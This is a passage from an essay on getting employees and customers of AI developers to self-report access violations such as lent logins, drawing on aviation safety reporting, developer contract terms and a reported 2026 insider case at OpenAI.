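Suppose losing her access would be a loss of 100 units to the analyst, and she thinks the chance of discovery is 10%. Her expected loss from staying silent is then 10 units. If the company takes away her access even when she reports the violation herself, she loses 100 units by reporting, so she will keep quiet. If it only asks her to change her password and explain what happened, she may lose just 2. Some people will report anyway out of conscience, but if the company relies on that, its most honest employees will lose the most.

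Aviation has the best-known alternative. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes names before it shares reports with the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that could punish the reporter. If the regulator learns of a violation another way, it generally doesn't fine or suspend someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. A 2005 US law gives medicine some similar protections. Reports that hospitals send to designated patient safety organizations are confidential, and most courts can't use them as evidence.

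Aviation is less lenient toward rule-breakers than people often assume. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and it excludes crimes and accidents. The analyst knew she was breaking a rule, so a pilot in her position would not qualify. Many airlines run their own reporting programs with the regulator. These programs exclude intentional disregard for safety, but they might accept someone who knowingly broke a minor rule and believed it was safe. An AI access program that forgave every well-intentioned violation would therefore be more lenient than the aviation system it was copying.

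When a pilot reports flying at the wrong altitude, the flight is usually over, but a lent login may still be working when someone reports it. A developer that receives an anonymous summary three weeks later can't disable that login. Access programs therefore need reports that are fast and specific enough to act on.

The contracts don't make reporting easy. OpenAI's addendum requires customers to report misuse to OpenAI, which can end their access and hold them liable without limit. The employer faces the same inequality as the analyst, but has much more to lose. If it reports a loan that caused no harm, it might lose a model that a whole team depends on. A manager who keeps quiet breaks the contract, but nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

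Strict terms are useful because the developer can't observe what happens inside the customer's company, and a customer that has to pay for the consequences is more likely to invest in good controls. Unlimited liability is also easier to defend when the possible damage has no obvious limit. The terms allow leniency but don't guarantee it. OpenAI may ask for further documents or assurances, or attach new conditions, instead of ending a customer's access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow access as well as withdraw it.

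Customers would probably report more if they knew in advance when the developers would choose the milder option. A developer could promise not to cut off a customer over a violation if the customer reports it within two days, has already contained it and can show that it caused no harm. The promise need not cover a customer that reports the same violation every month. The customer could make a similar promise to its staff. OpenAI's addendum requires notice of the misuse but doesn't expressly ask for the employee's name, so the customer may be able to give the account and the dates without identifying the employee.

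### Where leniency ends

Some insiders do intend harm. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, where he had no authority to attend meetings. The company found it on about September 30, two days after he allegedly planted it. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) adds that investigators found an identical device in his bag, and that he allegedly asked AI chatbots about meeting rooms and executives' calendars.

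OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on January 20, so the allegations remain unproven.

If these claims are true, the case has almost nothing in common with lending a login, because the engineer prepared the act, concealed it, and had no task that the device would have helped him finish. A log of model use would not have recorded the device. Insider-threat programs, which look for employees who may deliberately harm their employer, therefore combine computer logs with door records, video, personnel information and tips from colleagues.

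*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded to the arrest by calling for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access. They may well be justified, but badly designed controls would also give honest employees more reasons to find workarounds, and each workaround could add another harmless alert to the investigators' queue.

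The team that investigates espionage should probably not also receive employees' reports of their own violations, such as borrowing a password, because few employees would volunteer anything to it. A separate team could take those reports and pass a case to the investigators only when it meets written criteria, such as payment, contact with an unknown outsider, deliberate concealment or copying that no task required. Staff need to be able to read the criteria, or they will assume that every report gets passed on.

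A malicious insider could try to exploit this arrangement by admitting to a small violation to explain an odd login. So the employer's promise should cover only what the person disclosed, and it should lapse if what they said turns out to be false.
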